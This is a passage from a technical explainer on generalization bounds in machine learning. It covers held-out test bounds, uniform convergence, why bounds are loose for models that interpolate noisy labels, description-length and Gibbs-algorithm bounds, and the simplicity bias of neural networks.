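For a few learning rules, such as nearest neighbours, we know the exact error they approach as the data grow. For most models, the available theorems give only an upper bound on the error. These theorems, called generalization bounds, limit either a model's error on new observations or the gap between that error and its training error, and they hold with high probability. A low enough bound on the error shows that a model predicts well, but a model with a high bound may also predict well.

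### Two probabilities in one statement

A typical bound has this form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample,

true error ≤ training error + ε

A model's true error is its misclassification risk, averaged over all the observations that could arrive. The probability 1 − δ refers to the draw of the training sample. Suppose a thousand laboratories each draw their own sample and train a model on it, with δ = 0.05, ε = 0.03 and a training error of 0.02 every time. On average, at least 950 of the models would have a true error of 0.05 or less. The rest could have any error, and a laboratory cannot tell from the bound whether its own model is among them.

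Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that a bound on the gap between training error and true error does not by itself limit either error. A model with a training error of 0.45 and a true error of 0.46 has a gap of only 0.01, but with two balanced classes it is hardly better than guessing.

### A test on 10,000 held-out examples

The easiest bound to prove uses labelled examples that played no part in training. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, derives it from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its mean. For m test examples, the true error is within

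ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

of the test error with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.014. If the model misclassifies 1,200 of them, its true error is between 10.6 and 13.4 percent. The model is already fixed, so the 95 percent refers to the draw of the test examples.

This result bounds the error from below as well as from above. If we know that the Bayes risk is 10 percent, the test puts the model's excess risk between 0.6 and 3.4 percentage points. But it covers one model at one sample size, so it does not show whether the excess risk would approach zero as the data grow.

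Hoeffding's inequality is loose when errors are rare. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) describes Langford's exact alternative, which finds the largest error rate compatible with the number of mistakes. For a model with no mistakes in 10,000 tests, the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.2 percent on the true error, while the exact method gives 0.03 percent.

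Both calculations assume that nobody used the test examples to choose the model. If a researcher tests 1,000 models and reports the best, the guarantee has to hold for all 1,000 at once. Allowing each model's guarantee a failure probability of 0.05/1,000 achieves this and raises ε from 0.014 to 0.023.

### Why the training data need a stronger argument

Training also chooses a model by looking at the data. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess at random on 100 examples from two balanced classes. Each has a true error of 0.5, but the luckiest will typically make only about 34 mistakes. If we treated that classifier as if we had picked it in advance, ε would be 0.12 and we would wrongly conclude that its true error is at most 0.46.

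Nagarajan explains the mistake in terms of misleading samples, on which a model's error rate is far from its true error. Few samples are misleading for any one model, but a learning rule may return, for every sample, a model for which that sample is misleading. An interpolator of noisy labels always does this, because its training error is zero and its true error is at least the Bayes risk.

The usual remedy is uniform convergence, which requires the training error and the true error to be close for every model in a class at once. For the 1,000 guessers, dividing the failure probability among them gives ε = 0.22. The upper bound on the luckiest guesser's true error is then 0.56, and this bound holds.

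### A million bits and a million samples

The same division works for much larger classes. If a file of C bits can describe any model in the class, there are at most 2^C models. Giving each a failure probability of δ/2^C leads to

ε = √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For a million bits (125 kilobytes) and a million samples, ε is 0.59. The choice of δ barely matters, since ln(1/δ) is about 3 for δ = 0.05, while C ln 2 is about 693,000. Even for a model with zero training error, the upper bound on error is therefore 0.59. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) defines a vacuous bound as one that guarantees nothing better than random guessing. With two balanced classes, guessing has an error of 0.5, so this bound is vacuous. With ten balanced classes, guessing has an error of 0.9, so the same bound would be weak but not vacuous.

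Here ε depends only on the number of bits per sample. For a million samples, it falls to 0.19 with 100,000 bits and to 0.06 with 10,000. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) gives a version of the bound that divides the failure probability unequally. Models considered more plausible before seeing the data get a larger share and so a smaller ε, so a network with a short description can have a useful bound even if its class is enormous.

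Wilson cites a bound of this general kind showing that, with at least 95 percent probability, a network's error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6 percent, although the network has millions of parameters. Under the formula above, a bound that low with 50,000 training images would require describing the network in at most about 4,000 bits, even if it made no training errors.

A held-out test usually gives a much tighter result than a bound computed from the training data alone. Researchers still want such bounds, and Nagarajan gives two reasons. Labelled examples are expensive and could be used for training instead, and a good test score doesn't explain why the model predicts well on data it has never seen.

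### An interpolator with 20 percent label noise

Suppose there are two balanced classes, each label flips with probability 0.2, and the model fits every training label. The training error is then zero, so the upper bound equals ε. A valid bound must therefore be at least 0.2, the Bayes risk, except on the small fraction δ of samples where it may fail.

A useful bound must also be below 0.5, the error of random guessing. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018) points out that the range between the Bayes risk and 0.5 is narrow when the labels are noisy. With 40 percent of labels wrong, only values between 0.4 and 0.5 are both correct and informative. Nobody knows the exact Bayes risk of real data, but adding label noise on purpose guarantees that it is above zero.

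With a flip probability of 0.2, the true error is 0.2 + 0.6c, where c is the clean error. The limit that a bound places on c therefore depends on how far the bound is above 0.2. A bound of 0.35 means that c is at most 25 percent, and a bound of 0.21 means that it is at most 1.7 percent. If the bound settles at 0.25 as the data grow, the clean error could be anything from zero to 8.3 percent. The bound proves that the interpolator converges to the truth only if it falls to 0.2.

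### What each kind of theorem establishes

A lower bound is a theorem that the error is at least a certain amount.

| Known result | What follows | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Small upper bound on the true error at one sample size | The model predicts well at that size, except with probability δ | The error may stop improving with more data |
| Large upper bound | Almost nothing | Any error up to the bound, including the Bayes risk |
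| Upper bound on the excess risk that shrinks to zero | The rule is consistent | Convergence may be extremely slow |
| Positive lower bound on the excess risk at every large sample size | The rule is inconsistent | The remaining error may be tiny or large |
| No known lower bound | Nothing | The rule may be consistent or inconsistent |

The most common misreading of an upper bound is to take a large one as evidence that a model fails. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) compares the errors of linear classifiers trained on simulated data with several bounds. One bound, which applies to every linear classifier at once, fell from 1.000 with 50 samples to 0.441 with 5,000, while the actual error stayed at about 0.22 to 0.23. Someone who took the bound for an estimate would wrongly conclude that the classifier was useless at first and then improved greatly.

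Gorriz judges bounds by coverage, how often the true error is below the bound, and by tightness, how far below it is. A bound that always equals 1 has perfect coverage but is worthless. According to *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020), some kinds of bounds must sometimes be loose, staying above a positive constant while the excess risk goes to zero.

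A shrinking bound proves consistency only if it limits the excess risk. Uniform convergence shows that the model with the lowest training error has nearly the lowest true error in its class, but, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note, the best model in the class may still be bad. If the Bayes risk is 0.10 and the best straight-line boundary has an error of 0.30, a bound that shrinks to zero for straight-line classifiers proves only that the error converges to 0.30.

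When the bound limits the excess risk, that risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ and at most 1 otherwise, so its average over training samples is at most ε + δ. If ε and δ can both go to zero as the sample grows, the rule is consistent.

### How to prove that an error remains

To prove an upper bound, we have to rule out every way the model could fail, which is why the calculations above add up failure probabilities over a whole class. We can prove a lower bound by finding a single source of error that the model cannot avoid and showing that it doesn't shrink as the data grow.

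Suppose n training inputs are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the noise in each label is +1 or −1, and the difference between an interpolator and the true function has a slope of at most 2n. Straight lines between the points satisfy the slope condition if the true function is a straight line.

1. At each training input, the interpolator is wrong by exactly 1, because it reproduces the noise.
2. Within a distance of 1/(4n), the difference can change by at most 1/2. The interpolator is therefore wrong by at least 1/2 on an interval of width 1/(2n) around each training input.
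3. The n intervals do not overlap, so together they cover half of the inputs. The squared error there is at least 1/4, which makes the excess risk at least 1/8.

The sample size cancels in the last step, so this argument proves that every such interpolator is inconsistent, however it was trained. Karhadkar and colleagues' lower bound for smooth interpolators has the same structure, with a limit on the Sobolev norm instead of the slope.

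The conclusion depends on the limit on the slope. If the slope can reach 2n², the intervals shrink to a width of 1/(2n²), and the same steps give a lower bound of only 1/(8n). That bound goes to zero as n grows, so it doesn't settle whether the interpolator converges. Some interpolators with such slopes do converge, including the hypothetical function that equals the true one except in thin spikes.

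A polynomial that swings wildly between the training points shows that a model can fit the data exactly and still predict poorly, but it is not evidence against a fitting rule that would never produce that polynomial.

When no theorem is available, a series of held-out tests can provide evidence of inconsistency, as in the experiments with neural networks on growing training sets.

### Which inputs the errors fall on

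Even an exact value for the true error would not show which cases the model gets wrong. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. If 4 percent of patients are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and still be right for 95 percent of patients overall, as long as they are right for 99 percent of the others.

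If the overall error is e and a group makes up a fraction g of the population, the error within the group can be as high as e/g. An overall error of 2 percent allows an error of 20 percent in a group containing a tenth of the patients, and 100 percent in a group containing a fiftieth. To guarantee an error of at most 5 percent in every group containing at least a tenth of the patients, the overall error would have to be at most 0.5 percent. Barber and colleagues proved that, for prediction ranges that must be valid for every possible distribution, no method does essentially better than lowering the overall error in this way.

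If someone names the group in advance, a held-out test can check the model's error on it, but less precisely. Among 10,000 test patients, a group that makes up a tenth of them has 1,000 members, so ε is 0.043 instead of 0.014. A group that makes up a fiftieth has 200 members, and ε is 0.096.

### A single new case

A bound on the true error limits the average error over all the patients who could have come, but it does not show whether the prediction for a particular patient is right.

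One response is to give a range that contains the outcome with a stated probability. Split conformal prediction does this for any model, including an interpolator. In an example with 999 held-out patients:

1. Train the model on other patients.
2. Record how far each prediction for the held-out patients is from the actual outcome.
3. Sort these 999 errors and take the 950th smallest, say 8 units.
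4. For a new patient, report the prediction plus or minus 8.

The new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the range has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the outcome. But this chance is an average over the draw of all the patients, including the new one. It can be much lower for people with this patient's age and symptoms.

Barber and colleagues restate a theorem that, when measurements are continuous, any method that ensures 95 percent coverage at every individual input, for every possible distribution, must produce ranges of infinite average length. The sample almost certainly contains nobody with exactly the new patient's measurements, and without further assumptions the outcomes at that point could be anything. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes the same limit. If outcomes change smoothly with the measurements,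 methods that use similar patients can approach 95 percent coverage at each input as the data grow.

### Data from another distribution

All of these results fail when new observations come from a different distribution. Suppose a model has an error of 2 percent at one hospital, and a second hospital has a different mix of patients but the same relation between measurements and diagnosis. If no kind of patient is more than three times as common at the second hospital as at the first, the error there is at most 6 percent. If some kind of patient is 500 times as common, like the over-90s in the earlier nursing home example, the same calculation gives a bound of 1,000 percent, which is above 100 percent and so sets no limit.

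The relation between measurements and diagnosis can change too. If the second hospital has identical patients but stricter diagnostic criteria that reverse 15 percent of the labels, the model's error there could be as high as 17 percent. No number of unlabelled patient records would reveal the change, because the records look the same at both hospitals.

According to *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), theorems about changes in distribution usually bound the error on the new distribution by the error on the old one plus a measure of how far the two differ. The classical version also includes the optimum joint error, the smallest combined error that any single model in the class has on both distributions. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this term generally cannot be estimated without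 labels from the new distribution. With 500 labelled patients from the second hospital, a direct test would measure the model's error there to within about 6 percentage points.

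## Why are generalization bounds so loose for models that fit noise?

A model that fits noisy labels exactly must be flexible enough to fit almost any labels, and most generalization bounds grow with that flexibility. Several theorems show that certain kinds of bound can never be tight for such models. Other researchers have found bounds that these theorems don't cover, mostly by assuming more about the data.

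### The limit of infinite data

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, writes that classical theory already proves that any sufficiently well-behaved learner generalizes well in the limit of infinite training data. The theorem behind this claim assumes a fixed class of models with finite capacity. Capacity, also called the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way with two labels. Straight-line boundaries in a plane have a capacity of 3, because a line can split the corners of a triangle in every possible way but cannot do this for any set of four points. Capacity can differ greatly from the number of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the sine curves sin(αx), which have one parameter and infinite capacity.

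If a class has capacity d, the training and true errors of every model in it differ by at most about √(d/n), whatever the data distribution. With a capacity of one million and 400 million samples, this difference is at most about 0.05. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, every model has a true error of at least 0.10 and therefore a training error of at least about 0.05, so no model in the class can fit this many samples exactly.

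A rule that fits noisy labels at every sample size therefore needs a class whose capacity is infinite or keeps growing. If the capacity is always ten times the sample size, √(d/n) is 3.2 for a thousand samples and for a billion, which is useless as a bound on an error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1. Skalse's claim is true of a network of fixed size, but only once the sample is too large for the network to fit the noise. Skalse also says the open question is why networks generalize from samples that are small relative to what they can express, such as 50,000 images of digits for 500,000 parameters.

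### Random labels

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image data set with random ones and trained ordinary image-recognition networks on it. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks also had a low training error, and they classified new images well.

With ten equally common classes, a network trained on random labels has an error of 0.9 on new randomly labelled images. A bound that depends only on the architecture, the sample size and the training error has nearly the same value whether the training labels are random or correct. It must be at least 0.9 to be valid for random labels, so it is uninformative for correct labels too.

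Gradient descent reaches more than a small, simple part of what a network can express, because the same training procedure found networks that fit random labels. When Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common ways of restraining a network (altering the training images, penalising large weights, and disabling random units during training), test error rose only slightly.

Later work found the same behaviour without neural networks. Wilson shows that a Gaussian process, a kernel method that estimates its own uncertainty, fits CIFAR-10 exactly when some labels are altered. Its test error rises steadily with the share of altered labels.

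### Norms that grow with the sample

These experiments rule out bounds that ignore which model training produced. Many later bounds depend on properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested some of them on five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits. With ten times more data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds rose by a factor of about 4.8 because the weights moved further from their starting values. This problem was less severe when each training step used more examples.

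The labels in that experiment were correct, but noise in the labels is a second reason for norms to grow. As we saw for kernel methods, a function that fits a fixed share of the noise needs a norm that grows at least like √n. Standard norm-based bounds are proportional to the norm divided by √n, so these bounds don't go to zero as n grows for a model that interpolates noisy labels.

Such bounds can never fall below the noise level, but a bound just above it is still informative. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from this limit that the bounds must be vacuous. However, only a bound that tends to exactly the noise level proves convergence, so constant factors that theorists usually ignore become decisive.

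Zhou and colleagues calculated the error bound that the standard argument gives for linear regression with a few strong features and many weak ones. The bound is about 4(Q + T)σ, where Q is the largest prediction and T is the largest label. With 10,000 samples and normally distributed noise of variance 1, Q and T are both at least about 4, so the bound is at least about 32. The true error in the earlier example with 10 million weak features was about 1.002. More data makes the bound looser, because larger samples contain larger extreme values.

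A more careful proof would not help. Zhou and colleagues proved that the largest gap between training and true error, among all models with at most the interpolator's norm, grows without limit.

### A mirror image of the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter found a case where uniform convergence fails even when the class contains only the models that the learning algorithm produces, so a smaller class might work better but is not always enough.

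In their example, each input has an informative part, which determines the class, and an irrelevant part made of many random features. A linear classifier trained by one pass of gradient descent adds up a contribution from each part. Suppose there are a thousand times as many irrelevant features as training samples. For a new input, the informative part contributes 4 in the correct direction and the irrelevant part contributes a random amount of about 1 in either direction, so the classifier is wrong on fewer than one new input in 20,000. For a training input, the irrelevant part contributes 32 in the correct direction, because the classifier has stored those same random numbers.

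If we reverse the sign of every irrelevant number in the training set and keep the labels, the contributions become 4 and −32, so the classifier gets every example in this mirrored set wrong. The irrelevant numbers are random and symmetric around zero, so the mirrored set was exactly as likely to occur as the original.

Uniform convergence lets us exclude a small fraction δ of possible samples, but we must exclude the same samples for all models. If we exclude at most a quarter, some sample remains together with its mirror image. The model trained on one of them has a true error near 0 but misclassifies every example in the other. The bound on the difference between training and true error is therefore almost 1, even though every model in the class has a true error near 0.

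The same thing happened with an ordinary neural network that Nagarajan and Kolter trained to tell apart points on two nested spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The network had 100,000 hidden units, and its test error fell as the sample grew. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the new points, even when there were 60,000 of them.

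Zhou and colleagues obtained a similar result for regression with noisy labels. If the labels are pure noise, a minimum-norm interpolator trained on the mirrored inputs predicts −y for each original input with label y. Its squared error on the original sample averages 4σ², while its true error tends to σ². The difference is at least 3σ², but proving convergence would require a bound that tends to σ².

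In all these cases the model does worse on the mirrored sample than on new data. Peter Bartlett and Philip Long object in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that this does not matter for an upper bound on the true error, which only has to exclude models that do well on the training data but badly on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training error and true error in both directions, but they argue that existing proofs are all two-sided in effect. These include the proofs of PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover models drawn at random and depend on how far the distribution of those models is from one chosen before seeing the data.

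### Two sources that look alike

Bartlett and Long's theorem avoids this objection because it covers any bound on the excess risk that depends only on the trained model, the sample size and the allowed failure probability, however the bound is proved. The proof compares two sources of data.

In one data source, inputs never repeat, and the minimum-norm linear interpolator has an excess risk that shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √n. The other source has only 20,000 possible inputs, all drawn beforehand from the first. In a sample of 13,863 examples from it, about 6,900 inputs occur exactly once. The interpolator copies the noisy label at each of these, which adds σ² to the expected squared error when the input comes up again. These inputs are about 35% of the 20,000, so the excess risk is at least about 0.35σ².

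Replacing the labels of a repeated input with their average does not change the interpolator. The sample from the second source then consists of about 10,000 different inputs with one label each. We can choose the label noise in the first source to match these averages, so that someone who has only the trained model cannot tell which source it came from. A bound computed from the model alone must be large to be valid for the second source, so it is also large for the first, where the model predicts well.

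The theorem applies to any bound that is valid for a broad class of distributions and does not deteriorate sharply as the sample grows. For some well-behaved distributions and most sample sizes, such a bound exceeds a positive constant with probability at least one half, even though the excess risk on those distributions goes to zero.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* contains a similar argument without label noise. Suppose the whole population is 50,000 images, a network can fit any two-class labelling of them, and the training set contains 25,000 of them. A network that labels the training images correctly might also be right about the other 25,000, or it might be one of the many that fit the training images but do no better than chance on the rest, which gives a true error of about 0.25. If every labelling is possible, we cannot tell which from the training set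 and the network, so any estimate of the true error is off by at least 0.125 in one of the two cases.

Gastpar and colleagues proved that, for any class whose capacity is at least twice the sample size, no bound that depends only on the class, the training set and the trained model is close to the true error for every algorithm and every distribution.

Knowing the training algorithm may not be enough to estimate a model's error accurately. In an example with 11 labels, a learner from a natural family finds the true rule for some distributions and has an error of 10/11 for the others. Even with a full description of the learner, nobody can estimate its error to within 0.45 with a probability above 0.6, only slightly better than the one-half chance of being right by guessing at random between the two possible values.

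Given these results, a bound could still be tight for the networks and images people actually use, but it would have to be loose in other cases. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound state the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight. They also acknowledge that others may consider it unimportant for a bound to be tight in every case.

### Counting only the models that fit

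Zhou and colleagues kept uniform convergence by requiring training and true error to be close only for models that fit the training sample exactly. A model that does badly on a mirrored sample then no longer matters, because it does not fit that sample exactly.

With a few strong and very many weak Gaussian features, the worst true error among all interpolators whose norm is at most α times the minimum tends to exactly α²σ² as the data grow, where σ² is the noise variance. The minimum-norm interpolator has α = 1, so its error tends to σ² and it converges to the truth. An interpolator with 1.1 times the minimum norm has a total error of at most 1.21σ² in the limit, and one with twice the minimum norm has at most 4σ². The bounds for these larger norms matter because training outside linear regression rarely finds the exact minimum. In this setting, a low norm and an exact fit together guarantee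 a low error, but neither is enough alone.

The result fits a simple formula, which Zhou and colleagues suggested might hold more widely:

true error ≤ B²L/n

where B is the norm of the interpolator and L is the typical squared length of an input. In the earlier example with 10,000 samples, ten strong features and weak features of total variance 100, L is 110 and B² is about 100σ². The formula gives 1.1σ², close to the actual 1.002σ². An older theorem of the same shape has an extra factor of 200,000 log³ n, which is about 160 million for 10,000 samples.

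Norm-based bounds can be tight enough to prove that an interpolator of noisy labels converges. Koehler, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro proved such a bound for Gaussian inputs in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* and used it to derive the conditions for benign overfitting mentioned earlier. They also used it to prove consistency for some ℓ1 interpolators.

This does not contradict Bartlett and Long, because Gaussian inputs never repeat. The formula would be wrong for the source with 20,000 possible inputs, because it would give a total error near σ² when the actual total error is at least 1.35σ².

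### The cost of describing the noise

Wilson argues that bounds for neural networks need no new theory. One can give a model a mild preference for simple solutions instead of limiting what it can express. One of his examples is a polynomial of very high degree, trained with a penalty of γʲ times the square of the coefficient on xʲ. With γ = 2, a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalized 1,024 times as much as the same coefficient on the constant term. If the data lie on a line, the fitted polynomial is a line, but the same model can also fit pure noise.

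The matching bound is the one from the previous section that gives simpler models a larger share of the failure probability. To compute it, one trains a network, compresses it, and puts the training error and the compressed file size into the formula. A network that fits correct labels can have a small file and an informative bound, while one that fits random labels must have a large file and therefore a large bound. Bounds of this type therefore distinguish the two cases in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which capacity bounds cannot do.

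It is less clear what bounds based on description length achieve when some of the labels are wrong and the network fits them all. The description of any model that fits its training labels exactly must contain all the noise in them. If labels flip independently with probability p, no coding scheme chosen in advance can describe the network in fewer bits, on average, than the entropy of the flips, which is 0.47 bits per example for p = 0.1. The bound that Wilson uses is then at least √(0.47 × ln 2 / 2), or 0.40, however large the sample.

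A sharper bound applies to models with no training errors. A model with true error R fits n independent examples with probability (1 − R)ⁿ, which leads to a bound of 1 − 2^(−b) on the true error when describing the model takes b bits per example. The table gives the lowest value that each bound can approach as the data grow.

| Flip probability | Bayes risk | Nearest-neighbour error | Lowest value of Wilson's bound | Lowest value of the sharper bound |
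|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 (random labels) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

With 20 percent of labels wrong, Wilson's bound never guarantees better than random guessing. The sharper bound does, but it doesn't approach the Bayes risk, so it can't prove that an interpolator converges. PAC-Bayes bounds have the same limitation if every model they average over fits all the labels, because each of those models also encodes the noise.

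The bounds are loose because description length counts all the noise a model stores, even when that noise has little effect on its predictions for new inputs, as in Nikolaou's memorize-and-smooth rule. One can drop the stored noise and prove a good bound for what remains. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, setting the weights of the irrelevant features to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters and a small bound. But this bound covers only the reduced classifier. Extending it to the original requires a separate argument that the removed part is harmless on new inputs.

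### Training error at higher temperatures

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, found another way to tell correct labels from random ones using only the training data. They studied the Gibbs algorithm, which picks a network at random with a probability proportional to

(prior probability) × exp(−β × training error)

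When β is zero, the training data have no influence, and when β is large (a low temperature, by analogy with physics), the algorithm almost always picks a network with a very low training error. Previous bounds for this algorithm were roughly β/n, where n is the number of samples. For β = 64,000 and n = 8,000, that is 8.

At a large β, the training error is low for correct and random labels alike, but the path to it differs. With correct labels, the average training error falls quickly as β rises from zero. With random labels, it stays high for longer. Let A be the area under the curve of average training error against β. If the chosen network has no training error, its true error is, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the choice of network, at most

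2(A + ln(2√n/δ))/n

For 8,000 samples and δ = 0.05, an area of 800 gives a bound of 0.20, and an area of 2,800 gives 0.70.

Nobody can sample exactly from the Gibbs distribution of a large network. Maurer and colleagues approximated it with Langevin methods, which add random noise to each step of gradient descent. They trained networks on 8,000 images in two classes, from either handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. For random labels, the training error fell to about 0.1 or less while the bound stayed above 0.5. For correct labels, the bound was only slightly above the test error. On the full set of digits, with all ten classes, the bound was 0.25 for a network with a test error of 0.034, and 0.20 for one with a test error of 0.018.

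These numbers depend on a calibration that is not part of the theorem. Accounting for the approximation rigorously would have required impractically small training steps, so Maurer and colleagues instead multiplied the area by the smallest factor that raises the bound for random labels to at least one half, then used the same factor for the correct labels. This makes the bound valid for random labels. Its validity for correct labels depends on the assumption that the approximation distorts both areas in the same proportion, which they could justify only for a simplified linear model.

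The experiments also cover the two easiest cases, random labels and noise-free labels. The sharper bound in the table above is exact for random labels, and it would be exact for noise-free labels if the true function had a short description. It is loosest when a network fits a mixture of signal and noise.

### What the two sides disagree about

No one in this debate disputes the theorems, but part of the disagreement comes from using "benign overfitting" to mean two things. Wilson applies it to a model that could fit pure noise but still generalizes well on structured data. Description-length bounds account for that. Bartlett and Long, and Zhou and colleagues, apply it to a model that has fitted the noise in its own training labels and still predicts almost as well as possible. In this second case, the bounds that reach the right limit are those for linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

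The sides also differ on what a bound may assume. The theorems of Bartlett and Long and of Gastpar and colleagues apply to bounds that must hold for a very wide range of distributions. The successful bounds assume Gaussian inputs or use a prior that happens to suit real data. Wilson notes that his bound is valid for any prior fixed in advance, and that a poorly chosen prior only makes it loose.

In the classical theory, models from a low-capacity class have a small difference between training and true error, whatever the data. Recent explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of a single model, measured by its norm, smoothness or description length. Sterkenburg and colleagues, writing in August 2026, know of no theorem that links such a property to generalization in the same way.

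The length of a description depends on the coding scheme, so the same function can have a short code under one scheme and a long code under another. The guarantee also depends on the number of functions, not on whether they are simple in any ordinary sense. A thousand very convoluted functions have exactly the same guarantee as a thousand simple ones, as long as we choose them before seeing any data.

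Wilson's bound, an apparent counterexample, limits the error of an individual model by the length of its description. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound is tight only when models that fit the data also have short descriptions under the chosen scheme. Whether they do depends on the data, and the bound does not explain it.

Wilson accepts that the data matter. He cites evidence that both neural networks and real-world data favour functions with short descriptions, and he regards this match as the explanation. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the match itself needs explaining. They consider several possible reasons for it, including that the world is simple and that people collect and organise data in ways that create simple patterns, but endorse none. Skalse also relies on the match in the discussion below his 2023 post, where he calls it an assumption about the real world that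 mathematics cannot establish.

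## Does a cap on the probability of complex functions show that a network will find the true one?

Much of the evidence that neural networks favour functions with short descriptions comes from networks with randomly chosen parameters. Such a network is far more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complex one. This helps to explain why networks predict well after training on correct labels. When the labels are noisy, a network that fits them exactly cannot compute the true function, however probable that function was before training.

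### Probability and description length

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 outputs. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network could compute almost all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew its parameters at random up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(89r), so the most common one had a probability of about 1 percent. If all functions were equally likely, we would not expect any to appear twice.

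They explained this with a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, had derived for many kinds of system:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, and K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest description of f. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound is approximate because its derivation omits constant terms of unknown size.

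Strictly, K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the list of outputs. No algorithm can calculate it for every list, so researchers estimate it with a compression method. The Lempel–Ziv method reads a list from one end and starts a new piece whenever the list stops repeating something earlier. The estimate is the average number of pieces from reading the list in each direction, times the base-2 logarithm of the list's length. A function that copies its last input has the outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A list of 128 such outputs has three pieces (0, then 1, then a repetition that runs to the end), so its estimated K is 3 × 7 = 21. A constant function has an estimated K of 7.

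*Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi, 2022) reports that the default values a = 1 and b = 0 often work well. These values cap the probability at 0.8 percent for a constant function, 5 in 10 million for the copying function and about 10⁻³⁰ for a function with K = 100.

The cap follows from the fact that any probable function can be described briefly. A program can run through every parameter setting and list each function with its probability. A standard code then gives a function of probability P a description of about log₂(1/P) bits, so a function that occurs in a thousandth of all draws needs only about 10 bits. A function that needs a long description therefore cannot be probable.

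This works only if the program that maps parameters to functions is short. Dingle and colleagues tested a map that multiplies its input by a random 32 × 32 matrix and turns each result into 0 or 1. Some outputs were much more likely than others, but the likely ones were not especially simple, because describing the map means describing the whole matrix.

The cap does not prove that a network has any bias. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, which is within the cap for every function with K up to 128. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this, and their evidence for a bias comes from the sampling.

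The meaning of the bias is also disputed. Description length depends on the coding scheme, so every learner that prefers some functions to others has a simplicity bias under some scheme. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) therefore finds it not "very useful, or even meaningful" to treat a network's preferences as a stand-in for a universal standard of simplicity. This objection does not affect the measured link between probability and Lempel–Ziv complexity.

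### Simple functions that almost never occur

A cap on a function's probability sets no minimum, so a simple function can still be very improbable. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) compares two shapes into which short RNA molecules can fold. Both have a complexity of 21.4, but random RNA sequences produced one about 560 times as often as the other. The rarer shape depends on several isolated bonds, which are hard to form.

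Some neural networks also cannot compute certain simple functions. A perceptron, a network with a single unit, outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. No choice of weights makes it compute "exactly one of these two inputs is 1", so this function has probability zero despite its short description.

Larger networks can compute such functions but may have trouble learning them. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) studies parity functions, which report whether an odd number of k chosen inputs are 1. When the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing any k − 1 of the k gives no information about the answer, so a network can't learn the function one input at a time. The paper also describes work that used the strong simplicity bias of transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, to construct noisy data sets that they fail to learn.

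The reply to this objection is that functions far below the cap have little combined probability. In the 2019 paper, Dingle and colleagues showed that all the functions that fall short of the cap by a factor of at least 2^Δ have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ). For a factor of 1,024, this is about 0.2 percent. The bound holds because only parameter settings with unusually short descriptions can produce such functions, and there are few of these settings. Several systems, including a two-layer network, roughly followed this pattern.

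So a function drawn at random usually has a probability close to its cap, but this does not apply to a function fixed in advance, such as the true function behind a data set. The perceptron's missing function adds nothing to the total, so it is compatible with the bound.

### Many complex functions against a few simple ones

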